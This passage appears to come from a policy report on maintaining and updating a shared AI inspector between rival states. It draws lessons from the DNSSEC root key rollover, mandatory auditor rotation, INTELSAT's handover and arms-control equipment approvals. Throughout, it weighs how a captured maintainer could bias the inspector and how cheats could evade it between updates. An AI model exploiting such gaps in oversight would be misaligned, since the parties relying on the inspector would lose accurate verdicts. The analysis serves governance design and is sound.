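ICANN meant to change the key every three years, but the second change came exactly eight years after the first. In 2020 and 2021, the pandemic kept the outside representatives from travelling (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). For a time they attended ceremonies remotely, so other people had to unlock the deposit boxes for them.

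On 7 April 2020 IANA also amended its policy to let PTI make signatures further ahead than usual, and store them, if future ceremonies might be impossible. PTI and Verisign must agree to this and their executives must approve it, but the crypto officers' consent is not required. The precaution was sensible, because a closed border might otherwise have broken DNSSEC everywhere. But the officers cannot withhold signatures that PTI already holds. States that share a key should agree on such exceptions beforehand and decide who may invoke them, since one state could deliberately close its border to trigger an exception.

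PTI generated a new master key in April 2023, but the next obstacle was that the manufacturer of the devices holding it was ending support for them. The key would have outlived the devices, and the seven people in the locked room had no influence over how long the manufacturer would support them. PTI abandoned that key, bought devices from another company and generated a replacement key in April 2024.

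IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the rest of the schedule:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | PTI is due to mark the old key as revoked |
| 22 March 2027 | The old key is due to leave the root |

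The switch took place on time. As of 14 October, ICANN had reported no widespread problems, according to Digital Matters. The next day, ICANN reported that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Some small operators may have lost service and fixed it without reporting it, but a large failure would have been hard to miss.

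These changes are good evidence that a central body can update a vast number of machines it doesn't own, if it gives enough notice. They are weaker evidence about updates to an inspector. A new key does the same job as the old one, so resolvers give the same answers as before, but a retrained inspector might give different answers. Even with such a simple update, some machines fall behind. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5 per cent of the resolvers sending signals in 2026 still listed the 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

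### Thirty days of silence

Most resolvers accept a new master key automatically. PTI adds it to the root's list of keys and signs the list with the current key. When a resolver first receives a valid list containing the new key, it starts a timer. If the key is still in the list after 30 days, and the list is validly signed, the resolver trusts the key. APNIC (2026) quotes the full rule, which extends the wait if the first copy of the list has a lifetime of more than 30 days. The wait ensures that the resolver receives the new key in at least two valid lists before trusting it.

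The signals rose sharply after 10 February 2025, when the first 30 days ended. About 500 days after the new key appeared, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that sent signals trusted it, nearly the same share as in the first change.

The wait provides some protection, because if a thief stole the current key and used it to introduce another, PTI or anyone else watching the root would have a month to notice. But very few operators can have decided anything about the new key during those 30 days. They consented only by installing the software and leaving its settings alone. A few resolvers, such as PowerDNS Recursor, don't use the rule and get the new key through software updates, so their developers make the choice.

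An operator can refuse the new key by deleting it. But once the root switches to that key, the operator's resolver rejects every answer, and ICANN warned that users of such a resolver would lose internet access. The operator could keep them online by switching off signature checks, which would leave them unprotected from forged answers. Either way, refusing would hurt the operator's own users without stopping the change.

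ICANN does consult people about larger changes. In early 2026 it asked for comments on a plan to change the root's signature method. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) counts 12 submissions, including a late one from ICANN's own security committee, ranging from broad support to technical objections. Twelve replies may be enough to find a technical flaw, but they can hardly represent everyone who relies on the root.

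A 30-day rule for a shared inspector would give the maintainer the same advantage that the IAEA Secretariat had when the Board only took note of its plans. Thirty days would also have been far too short to find the SolarWinds backdoor. The rule might suit a scheduled replacement of a signing key, which does not change the inspector's verdicts. Silence should count as refusal when the update is a retrained model or new guidance.

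### If someone can forge the signature

The locks, cameras and crypto officers protect the master key from theft, but they can't stop someone who can forge its signature without the key. A forger wouldn't need to enter the building, and the auditors could again report no exceptions for the year. Requiring three or five signatures for an update wouldn't stop someone who could forge them all.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so organisations had adopted the affected methods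 without knowing they were weak.

The root's master key is 2,048 bits long and uses RSA, a method from the 1970s. The joint statement doesn't say whether RSA is affected. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. The root will probably take longer. ICANN's plan, which predates the announcement, is to replace RSA in about 2029 with an elliptic-curve method that a large quantum computer could also break.

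Even that switch is awkward because, as Arends explains, carrying both kinds of signature would push some DNS messages past the usual 1,232-byte limit. ICANN would therefore shorten Verisign's RSA keys to 1,536 bits to limit the extra traffic. Most post-quantum signatures are much larger than either kind.

The 30-day rule would do little to help replace a root key if people could forge its signatures, because resolvers accept a new key based on the old key's signature. A forger who controlled the answers reaching a resolver for a month could use the same rule to install their own key. The genuine replacement would have to arrive another way, such as through a software update, and the software's developers would then decide which root key to trust.

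The parties to a shared inspector could prepare for this more easily. They could require two kinds of signature from the start, much like the hybrid encryption proposed for TLS. If one method failed, engineers from each party could bring new keys to the few guarded rooms where the inspector runs and check them together. ICANN could never do that for every resolver on the internet.

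## Does rotating the maintainer prevent capture?

PTI runs both sites that hold the root key, and it has no fixed date on which it must hand the key to another operator. The parties to a shared inspector could set such a date by rotating custody, with each maintainer holding the keys, weights and facilities for a fixed term before passing them to the next. This would limit how long any maintainer had control. Each successor could also examine what the previous maintainer did, and would have a reason to, because the parties would blame the successor for any fault it left in place.

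### Five holders instead of one

Suppose an inspector runs for 20 years, and each maintainer has a 10 per cent chance of being captured for its whole term. The table compares one maintainer with five in succession.

| Time under capture | One holder for 20 years | Five holders for four years each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Four years | 0% | 33% |
| Eight years | 0% | 7.3% |
| Twelve years or more | 10% (all 20 years) | 0.9% |

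If each of five holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the chance of at least one captured term is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The expected share of time under capture is still 10 per cent. Rotation makes a long capture very unlikely but a short one more likely.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what successors can repair. Suppose every honest successor reverses what a captured holder did and corrects the old verdicts. The only verdicts still wrong after 20 years would then come from a captured final term and any unbroken run of captured terms leading up to it. Their expected share is about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under a single holder. But if successors never find a bias and each builds on the last version, the inspector will be biased for an expected 26 per cent of the time.

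Rotation is worse still when one bad term does permanent damage, because it raises the chance of that damage from 10 to 41 per cent. To bring that chance back to 10 per cent, the parties would have to cut the risk from each holder to about 2 per cent.

Shorter terms could prevent capture if it happens gradually. If the risk that a maintainer grows too friendly with the people it inspects rises evenly to 10 per cent over 20 years, it is about 2 per cent after four. But a maintainer's own government can give it orders from the first day. If rival states took turns as maintainer, each might favour itself during its turn. Fear of what the next maintainer would do might restrain the earlier ones, but the last would have no successor to fear.

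### What a successor can undo

| What a captured maintainer did | What an honest successor could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Biased the thresholds, instructions or guidance | Restore the old text and rerun stored records | Any penalties or retaliation that followed a false verdict |
| Retrained the model to favour one party | Return to an earlier version, if one exists without the bias | The same, plus the work of redoing honest repairs made since |
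| Hid a forbidden training run | Find the run in old records | The forbidden model, perhaps in many copies |
| Passed one party's secrets to another | Stop the leak | The rival's knowledge |
| Copied the signing key | Replace the key | Anything the thief has already signed or installed |
| Destroyed old records and versions | Very little | No means of checking earlier verdicts |

Rotation is a suitable defence against the biases in the first two rows, provided the parties themselves keep every old version of the inspector and the records it judged. It is a poor defence against the rest, and it increases the risk of leaks because five organisations, rather than one, would learn the secret tests and handle the private data. The parties could reduce these dangers by rotating only the work of preparing updates. Several custodians could hold the signing keys and the archive throughout, and the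 parties would replace any credentials that a departing maintainer had used.

### What happened when companies had to change auditors

Company auditors do a comparable job. They read private records, judge them against agreed rules and publish a short opinion. One difference is that companies choose and pay their own auditors, as AI developers would under the plans Weil criticised.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer. Member states may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it employs more than one firm jointly. The old firm then cannot audit that client again for four years. The partners in charge of an audit must leave it after seven years, even if their firm stays. These limits are mainly meant to reduce the "familiarity threat", the danger that auditors who know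 a client too well stop questioning it. The United States requires partners to change but not firms, and its audit regulator dropped a proposal for firm rotation under political pressure.

New audit firms do look at different things. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) studied 6,103 annual audits of 1,542 companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. He compared the "key audit matters", the issues an auditor publicly names as most significant. On average, 19 per cent of these were new in years without a change, 22 per cent after a change of partner and 37 per cent after a change of firm. After he adjusted for other differences between companies, a new firm added 18 percentage points and a new partner only 3.

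After a change of firm, auditors added an average of 1.03 matters and dropped 1.12 of the previous year's, so the new list was different but not necessarily better. A new maintainer might likewise find a bias its predecessor had missed and stop testing for one its predecessor had tracked. An American study of partner changes by Laurion and colleagues (2017), which Federsel summarises, gives more direct evidence that successors find mistakes. After the change, companies made errors in their accounts as often as before, but they discovered and announced more of them.

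Evidence on how rotation affects audit quality is mixed. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Audit firms there served three-year terms, renewable twice. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. Another study, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, described in Bocconi University's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, found that audits were best in the final term, when the firm could no longer hope for reappointment.

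Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied Italy from 2006 to 2012, when companies had to rotate both their audit partners and their audit firms. They measured, among other things, how much of a company's reported profit came from unusual accounting estimates, which can be a sign of manipulation. Their measures fell by 26 to 36 per cent after a change of partner, and changing the firm brought no further improvement.

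South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms from 2006 to 2010. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, by Kwon, Lim and Simnett, found no effect on quality, according to Federsel's summary. He also cites a 2015 Korean study by Kim and others that found better audits after mandatory changes of audit firm than after voluntary ones. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, by Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), concluded that the policy had failed and that longer service by the same firm generally improved audits.

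Carrera and colleagues (2007) showed in *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* that the authorities never enforced the rotation rule, though people often cite Spain as a country that tried rotation and gave up. The evidence from that period is therefore about the expectation of rotation. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found in *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence* that this expectation did not make auditors more likely to warn that a company might fail.

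Changing audit firms also costs money. In Italy, Cameran and colleagues found that departing firms charged 7 per cent more than normal in their last year. New firms charged 16 per cent less in their first year despite working 17 per cent more hours, but later raised their fees enough to more than recover the discount. Departing firms did not reduce their effort, which is some reassurance that a maintainer would keep up its work as its term ends. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, which covers Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018, also reports significant discounts from incoming firms.

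European lawmakers hoped that rotating auditors would reduce the dominance of the Big Four, the largest audit firms. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a 2026 seminar paper, estimates that any such effect was "limited or absent". ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* reports that the reform made auditors more independent but did not affect competition as intended. Of the 555 firm changes in the European sample, 72 per cent were from one Big Four firm to another.

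Even fewer organisations could probably maintain an AI inspector. If only two could, they would take turns, and each might overlook the other's faults in the hope that the other would later do the same.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A list of key audit matters shows what auditors focused on, while accounting estimates are indirect evidence of whether they restrained the company. A new firm could examine new subjects and still make more mistakes because it doesn't know the business.

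The comparisons also differ. Cameran and colleagues found lower quality in the first three years, which shows that new auditors need time to learn, but not how good the audits would have been if the old firm had stayed for another decade. The two Italian findings about early and final terms can be reconciled, since an auditor in its final term knows the client well and no longer needs to please it, which both give it reason to do better work.

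The prospect of changing firms may also matter more than the change itself. Horton and colleagues point out that a new partner might protect the firm's reputation by leaving a colleague's mistakes alone. But in Italy, both partners knew that a rival firm would eventually take over the files and might embarrass them. Firm rotation may therefore have made partner rotation work, even though the year of the firm change brought no extra benefit. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no Italian data from a period when only partners had to change.

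This evidence suggests that if a shared inspector passes to a maintainer from another organisation, the new maintainer will look in places the previous one didn't. It gives much less support for expecting verdicts to improve immediately.

### How INTELSAT replaced its manager

INTELSAT, the international organisation that ran the first global communications satellite system, carried out a planned transfer of technical control in the 1970s. Its members created it in 1964, and COMSAT, an American company set up under a 1962 law, managed the satellites. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the other members accepted these terms quickly in return for a promise to renegotiate them.

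The new treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in February 1973. It gave COMSAT a last contract of six years and set deadlines for replacing it:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1974 | The Board begins a study of permanent management, with reports from at least three consultants from different parts of the world |
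| 31 December 1976 | A Director General takes office and starts to supervise COMSAT |
| February 1977 | The Board recommends a structure for INTELSAT's own staff |
| February 1978 | The member states adopt a structure |
| February 1979 | COMSAT's contract ends and the new arrangements are in full operation |

INTELSAT began building its own skills long before the last deadline. A Secretary General took over accounts, charges and traffic forecasts while COMSAT kept the engineering. Engineers nominated by members helped assess satellite designs. The Secretary General could also send observers to COMSAT's negotiations over major contracts, but they could not take part. COMSAT had to give the Secretary General the information needed to report on its performance, and give Board members any information they needed to do their jobs. Under the transition rules in JAXA's *Annex D*, COMSAT gave up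 a task only when the Board found INTELSAT's staff ready for it, until the six-year contract began.

The contract ended slightly early, on 31 December 1978. According to COMSAT's *Satellite Pathways* (1979), INTELSAT had by then taken over both control centres and nearly all operations. The number of ground antennas using the system had tripled, from 79 at the end of 1972 to 237, so the handover evidently did not stop the system from growing. But COMSAT kept two technical contracts and a laboratory contract, because INTELSAT still needed some of its expertise, though it could now choose what to ask COMSAT to do.

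The fixed date probably mattered because COMSAT could not prolong its role by declaring its successor unready. A shared inspector would need a similar date, a successor team working alongside the old one, and a duty on the old team to hand over the training data, code, test results and reasons for past changes. The successor should run its own tests before it reads those reasons, since they could lead it to overlook a bias. Federsel raises the same worry about the file that a departing European auditor must pass on.

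INTELSAT made this transfer only once, among mostly friendly countries, and it took almost six years. At that pace, a maintainer with a four-year term would have to start training its successor before it had learned the job itself. An AI handover might be faster because much of what the successor needs is in files, but it would also need the judgement of experienced engineers, which the files don't contain.

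### Rotating only the reviewer

The parties could instead keep one maintainer and regularly change the outside team that tests its updates. The evidence on auditors fits this plan better than it fits rotating the maintainer, because a company still prepares its own accounts when it changes auditors. The European figures suggest that the whole team should come from a new organisation. Replacing only the team's head would probably change little.

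Suppose the maintainer has a 10 per cent chance of being captured for all 20 years, and each of five successive review teams has a 30 per cent chance of finding the resulting bias. All five will miss it 17 per cent of the time, so the chance that a bias exists and survives every review is 1.7 per cent. If one team does all five reviews with the same tests, it might miss the same bias each time, and the chance of a bias surviving could rise to 7 per cent. A captured reviewer also does less harm than a captured maintainer, because it can stay silent or leak what it reads but can't install anything.

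Very short terms for reviewers would be a mistake. If reviewers need as long to learn the job as Italian auditors did, a team replaced every two years would never do its best work.

If the parties change only the reviewer, they may find a fault that no one but the maintainer can repair. They could solve this by choosing at least one review team that could take over, and giving it enough access to practise retraining the model. The maintainer would then have a rival who knew its work, which may be what made Italian partners more careful. A reviewer that wanted the maintainer's job would have a motive to exaggerate faults, so the parties should act only on faults that another team can reproduce.

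## Can rivals approve new equipment before it is out of date? Arms control inspections

Every extra check on an update to a shared inspector gives cheats more time to exploit the old version. Rival states have had to approve one another's inspection equipment for decades, so we can measure how long approval took. Their task was easier in one way, because a camera or a neutron detector measures something physical and both sides can test it on a known object. There is no agreed test for hidden bias in a retrained model.

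### Why each upgrade reopens the argument

The host country fears that inspection equipment will pick up secrets the agreement doesn't cover. The inspectors fear that any equipment the host provides will give false readings. Even if both sides trust a device, they have no reason to trust its replacement until they have examined it.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dealt with these fears by dividing up the equipment. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host supplied the satellite receivers that confirmed the location of missile silos. The two sides first tested the receivers at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by each side. The inspectors then sealed the receivers until the inspection team reached the silo. The inspecting side normally supplied the neutron detectors, which were used to confirm that objects the host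 declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The host could partly dismantle the detectors before an inspection, and its own staff took the readings. It could also impound any item that seemed able to do more than the inspection required.

### From film to digital cameras

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs, and both the observing and the observed state received copies. It was signed in 1992, took effect in 2002, and had 34 members in 2018.

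The treaty limits how much detail the pictures may show. For ordinary photographs the limit is 30 centimetres, which is enough to make out a tank but not its antenna, so a sharper camera has to fly higher. Every sensor must also be on sale to all the members. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, lists five steps for certifying one:

1. The state that wants to use the sensor makes long test flights to find the altitudes at which it reaches the limit.
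2. It sends the other members detailed documents on the sensor, the software and the test flights.
3. It demonstrates the certification procedure to them.
4. They meet to settle the remaining questions.
5. They attend the final examination and sign a document that confirms the permitted altitudes.

Spitzer, a physicist who observed the treaty's working group on sensors, also describes the change from film to digital cameras. A German company presented a large digital mapping camera in 2000. The working group began intensive work on digital cameras in 2006, and in 2008 it checked which ones were on the market. The members' joint commission could admit them without the treaty being ratified again, but only by consensus. It could decide nothing from January 2011 to July 2012 because Greece and Turkey were arguing about whether Cyprus could join the treaty. Russia presented the first digital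 system for certification in 2013, and the United States took eight months to sign the certificate. The system made its first treaty flight in July 2014, eight years after the intensive work began.

Some American agencies suspected that Russia's digital camera would gather more information than film did. Others answered that the 30-centimetre resolution limit was the same for both, and they prevailed. The suspicion had some basis, since digital colour pictures are more useful than black-and-white film of the same resolution. But every member could get the same benefit by switching to digital cameras.

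Digital files are also easy to alter, so the members had to agree on how to protect them. Inspectors from the observed state fly on the aircraft and check its altitude. After the flight, the storage devices travel under seal to a processing station, where experts from both sides watch the raw data being processed, copied and erased. Agreeing on these procedures probably took a good part of the eight years, and the members would not have to repeat it for the next digital camera.

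The United States had argued for digital cameras since 2005, but years of bureaucratic and budget delays kept it from awarding a contract for its own until 2016. It expected certification in late 2020 or early 2021. Until then, Russia's digitally equipped aircraft may have had an edge over the ageing American ones, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020). This gave the United States a reason to delay Russian equipment, though there is no proof that it did so.

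Heat-sensing cameras faced an even longer delay. The treaty had allowed them since 1992, but in 2019 no state could certify a modern one because the commission's old test procedure, which was for an earlier technology, had lapsed. Germany had bought a heat-sensing system for its new aircraft but could not use it until the commission agreed on another test.

### The refusal of September 2018

Russia next sought certification of a new aircraft, the Tu-214. Inspectors joined four demonstration flights between 21 and 29 May 2018, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). In September, 72 experts from 23 states spent ten days examining the aircraft at an airfield near Moscow, TASS reported.

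All the members had to agree to certify the aircraft. On 11 September every delegation signed except the American one, which gave no reason. The members had already approved the aircraft's camera for two other Russian planes (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). A week after the refusal, a State Department official told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States announced on 19 September that it would agree, and signed on 24 September.

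The refusal lasted 13 days, and Russia lost no flights because nobody flew under the treaty that year. Georgia had refused since 2012 to let Russia fly over its territory. It was protesting Russian restrictions on flights in a ten-kilometre border zone near Abkhazia, a region that had broken away from Georgia. In 2018 this dispute led to a deadlock that grounded every member, which did more damage than any dispute about equipment.

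The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020, citing Russian violations, and later told Russia that it would not rejoin, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia left in December 2021. It had first set aside money for the Tu-214 in 2006 but could use the aircraft over the United States for only about two years.

### Approving what a chemical instrument can recognise

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats equipment and reference data separately. Under its verification annex, the OPCW's Secretariat draws up a list of equipment, and the conference of member states approves it. An inspected state can check the equipment on arrival and turn away anything that doesn't match its approved description. An approved instrument's results also depend on the OPCW's reference database, so additions to the database need approval too.

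This database is the closest precedent for an AI inspector's reference data. A new entry changes what inspectors can find without changing the convention's wording or the instrument.

Laboratories propose entries by submitting their measurements. The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) requires at least three specialists in the measuring technique to reach consensus and approve the entries in writing. The director-general then asks the Executive Council to approve the list. Any member state can get copies of the data and raise concerns before the Council meets. The Secretariat may correct misprints on its own, but replacing an entry requires the full process.

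The OPCW's decision of 2023, its decisions of March 2024 and October 2024, and OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) give these dates:

| Specialists cleared the data | Council decided | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| September 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months |
| April 2024 | October 2024 | 6 months |
| September 2024 | July 2025 | 10 months |
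| April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |

No state raised concerns before the July 2025 decision. The OPCW released the updated database in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The specialists had cleared the entries in that release 9 to 16 months earlier. Much of the delay arose because the specialists and the Council each meet only a few times a year. The specialists can evaluate some data by email between meetings, but the Council still has to approve the result.

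Four measurements on the July 2025 list took far longer. The specialists first evaluated them at their 19th, 34th or 36th meeting and returned to them at their 59th. The specialists now meet about twice a year, and at that rate the gap was roughly 11 to 20 years. One measurement was of a salt of a nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, and two were of riot control agents. The database already held other kinds of measurement for all four chemicals, so inspectors could still recognise them.

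The decision does not explain the wait, but all four substances are outside the convention's schedules (its lists of controlled chemicals), and states have long been cautious about data on unscheduled chemicals. Since 1997, inspectors have needed the inspected state's agreement to use such data. The Council repeated this condition in October 2017, when it approved more data of this kind, including data on the two riot control agents. The restriction presumably protects companies, because a larger library could also reveal what a factory is lawfully making.

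The right to refuse reference data could also protect a state that is cheating. The 2025 additions include ingredients, by-products and breakdown products of the nerve agents that states added to the schedules after the Salisbury poisoning. These traces may be the best evidence left once the agent itself has decayed, yet an inspected state can refuse to let inspectors use the data during an inspection. If the parties to a shared AI inspector allowed a similar opt-out, each report should state which reference data the inspector did not use, because the other parties could otherwise mistake a partial check for a full one.

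Changing the schedules was slower than adding reference data. The Salisbury agent was not on them at the time of the March 2018 attack. The Council recommended an addition in January 2019, but one state objected, according to a text of the later decision published by the Government of Canada. The conference of all members adopted the change on 27 November 2019, almost 21 months after the attack. Chemistry World reported that the change made the first additions to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997.

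The Chemical Weapons Convention remains in force, and the database specialists met again in September 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. The OPCW can therefore tolerate delays that would leave an AI inspector out of date.

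### Replacing a 30-year-old detector

New START required different approval for different equipment:

| Equipment | Approval needed | If the host did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with the same purpose and characteristics, but not identical | Agreement through diplomatic channels before delivery | No approval |
| Replacement with a different purpose or characteristics | Agreement in the treaty's joint commission | No approval |
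| New model of neutron detector | Permission, after the host had up to 30 days to examine one | No approval |
| First list of aircraft types for carrying inspectors | None, unless the host objected within ten days | Approval |

The joint commission, called the Bilateral Consultative Commission, also wrote more detailed rules. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate the machines that play back data from missile tests. Another agreement that year covered devices for detecting whether someone had opened a sealed container. The devices had to be on sale to both sides, and a host that refused one had to explain why within 30 days.

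The neutron detectors were harder to replace. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had designed them in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018), an article in Sandia Lab News, reports that the team ended up calling retired suppliers to look for spare parts. But the annex specified Sandia's custom-built detector and a particular maker's counter, so the United States could not simply bring in a newer model.

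After lengthy talks, the commission changed the text on 11 April 2017. It replaced the names with a general description: two neutron detectors with a counting time of 5 to 150 seconds, and two electronic counters. The agreement also barred any detector that could measure other kinds of radiation, and it let both sides put seals on the carrying cases. Russia examined the new model for 30 days. By 1 February 2018, less than ten months after the decision, American inspectors had used it in Russia.

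Russia gained from this too, because it needed a working detector to show American inspectors that an object was not a warhead. If no detector worked, the inspection went ahead without that proof. A party that was cheating under a shared AI inspector would have less reason to cooperate, because repairing the inspector might expose the cheating.

New START no longer provides a way to settle such questions. Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in February 2026, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank.

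### An equipment list for a treaty not yet in force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an inspection equipment list that nobody can approve yet. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires the conference of member states to approve the list at its first session. The conference cannot meet until the treaty takes effect, and some of the required states have not ratified it. In an inspection under the treaty, inspectors would bring sealed and calibrated equipment, and the inspected state could check the seals on arrival.

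The programme of CTBTO's *CTBT Science and Technology Conference 2021* (2021) includes a talk on the "first comprehensive draft list" of inspection equipment, 25 years after the nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature. Missing ratifications block formal approval of the list, so this case is poor evidence about whether rivals can agree on equipment. It does show the danger of waiting until an agreement has started to approve equipment. The parties to a shared AI inspector should settle their test procedures before their agreement starts and choose which version of the inspector to test at the last moment.

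### How often consensus was the obstacle

No country permanently vetoed a particular device in any of these cases. The clearest obstruction came from the United States, which withheld its signature for about eight months over the first Russian digital camera and for 13 days over the Tu-214. Most of the other delays came from missing test procedures, fixed meeting dates, slow purchasing and quarrels over territory.

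This record probably makes consensus look better than it is. Governments rarely propose equipment they expect a rival to reject, and a proposal withdrawn early leaves no formal decision to count. Open Skies and New START were also reciprocal, so a state that blocked a rival's camera could expect its own next camera to be blocked in return. With a shared inspector, every party gets the same update, so a state that is cheating can block it without putting a separate device of its own at risk. It would have to weigh the risk of being caught against its wish to catch others.

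Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months gives a way to compare the delays:

| Change | Time taken | Cycles of AI change in that time |
|---|---|---|
| First digital cameras under Open Skies, from intensive work to use | 8 years | 4 to 16 |
| Adding the Salisbury agent to the schedules, from attack to decision | 21 months | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Chemical reference data, from specialists' approval to release | 9 to 16 months | 0.4 to 2.7 |
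| New START detectors, from the commission's decision to use | Under 10 months | Up to 1.7 |
| Tu-214, from first demonstration to certificate | 4 months | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The members approved the Tu-214 quickly, partly because they already knew its camera and had a procedure for testing digital equipment, which had taken them years to work out. The parties to a shared AI inspector could also reuse a test procedure, but cheats would learn from it, so the parties would have to keep changing the secret test cases.

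Limiting what the equipment could reveal seems to have helped most. Open Skies members could accept a better camera because its images still had to stay within the 30-centimetre resolution limit, and Russia could accept an unfamiliar detector because it measured only neutrons. Limiting an AI inspector's reports to a single yes or no would similarly guard against spying, but the answer could still be biased.

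Technical working groups and joint tests also narrowed disagreements. By the time chemical data reached the OPCW's Council, specialists had dealt with most of the technical objections. But the Open Skies working group could not break the commission's deadlock over Cyprus. Letting both sides buy or dismantle the equipment reduced fears of hidden functions, though an AI model is much harder to understand by taking it apart.

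New START treated silence as approval for types of aircraft but not for detectors. Parties sharing an AI inspector could likewise treat silence as approval for routine hardware replacements but not for retrained models.

States also kept using the old equipment while they examined the new. This worked well enough for film cameras and neutron detectors, which continued to measure the same things. It would work poorly for an AI inspector that somebody had learned to evade. The same problem limits the proposal to let a majority extend expiring updates.

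New START's 30-day limit is a more promising model, especially if a refusal must come with reasons. Suppose, as before, that a new evasion appears every six months. The maintainer takes two weeks to prepare a repair, the approvers take 30 days to examine it, and installation takes another week. The inspector would be open to evasion for about 51 days out of 182, or 28 per cent. If approval took nine months, as it did for the fastest entries in the latest chemical database, the next evasion would appear before the parties had repaired the last one. But a deadline only forces the approvers to answer, and 30 days, though enough to examine a neutron detector, may not be enough to find a bias that someone has hidden in a model.
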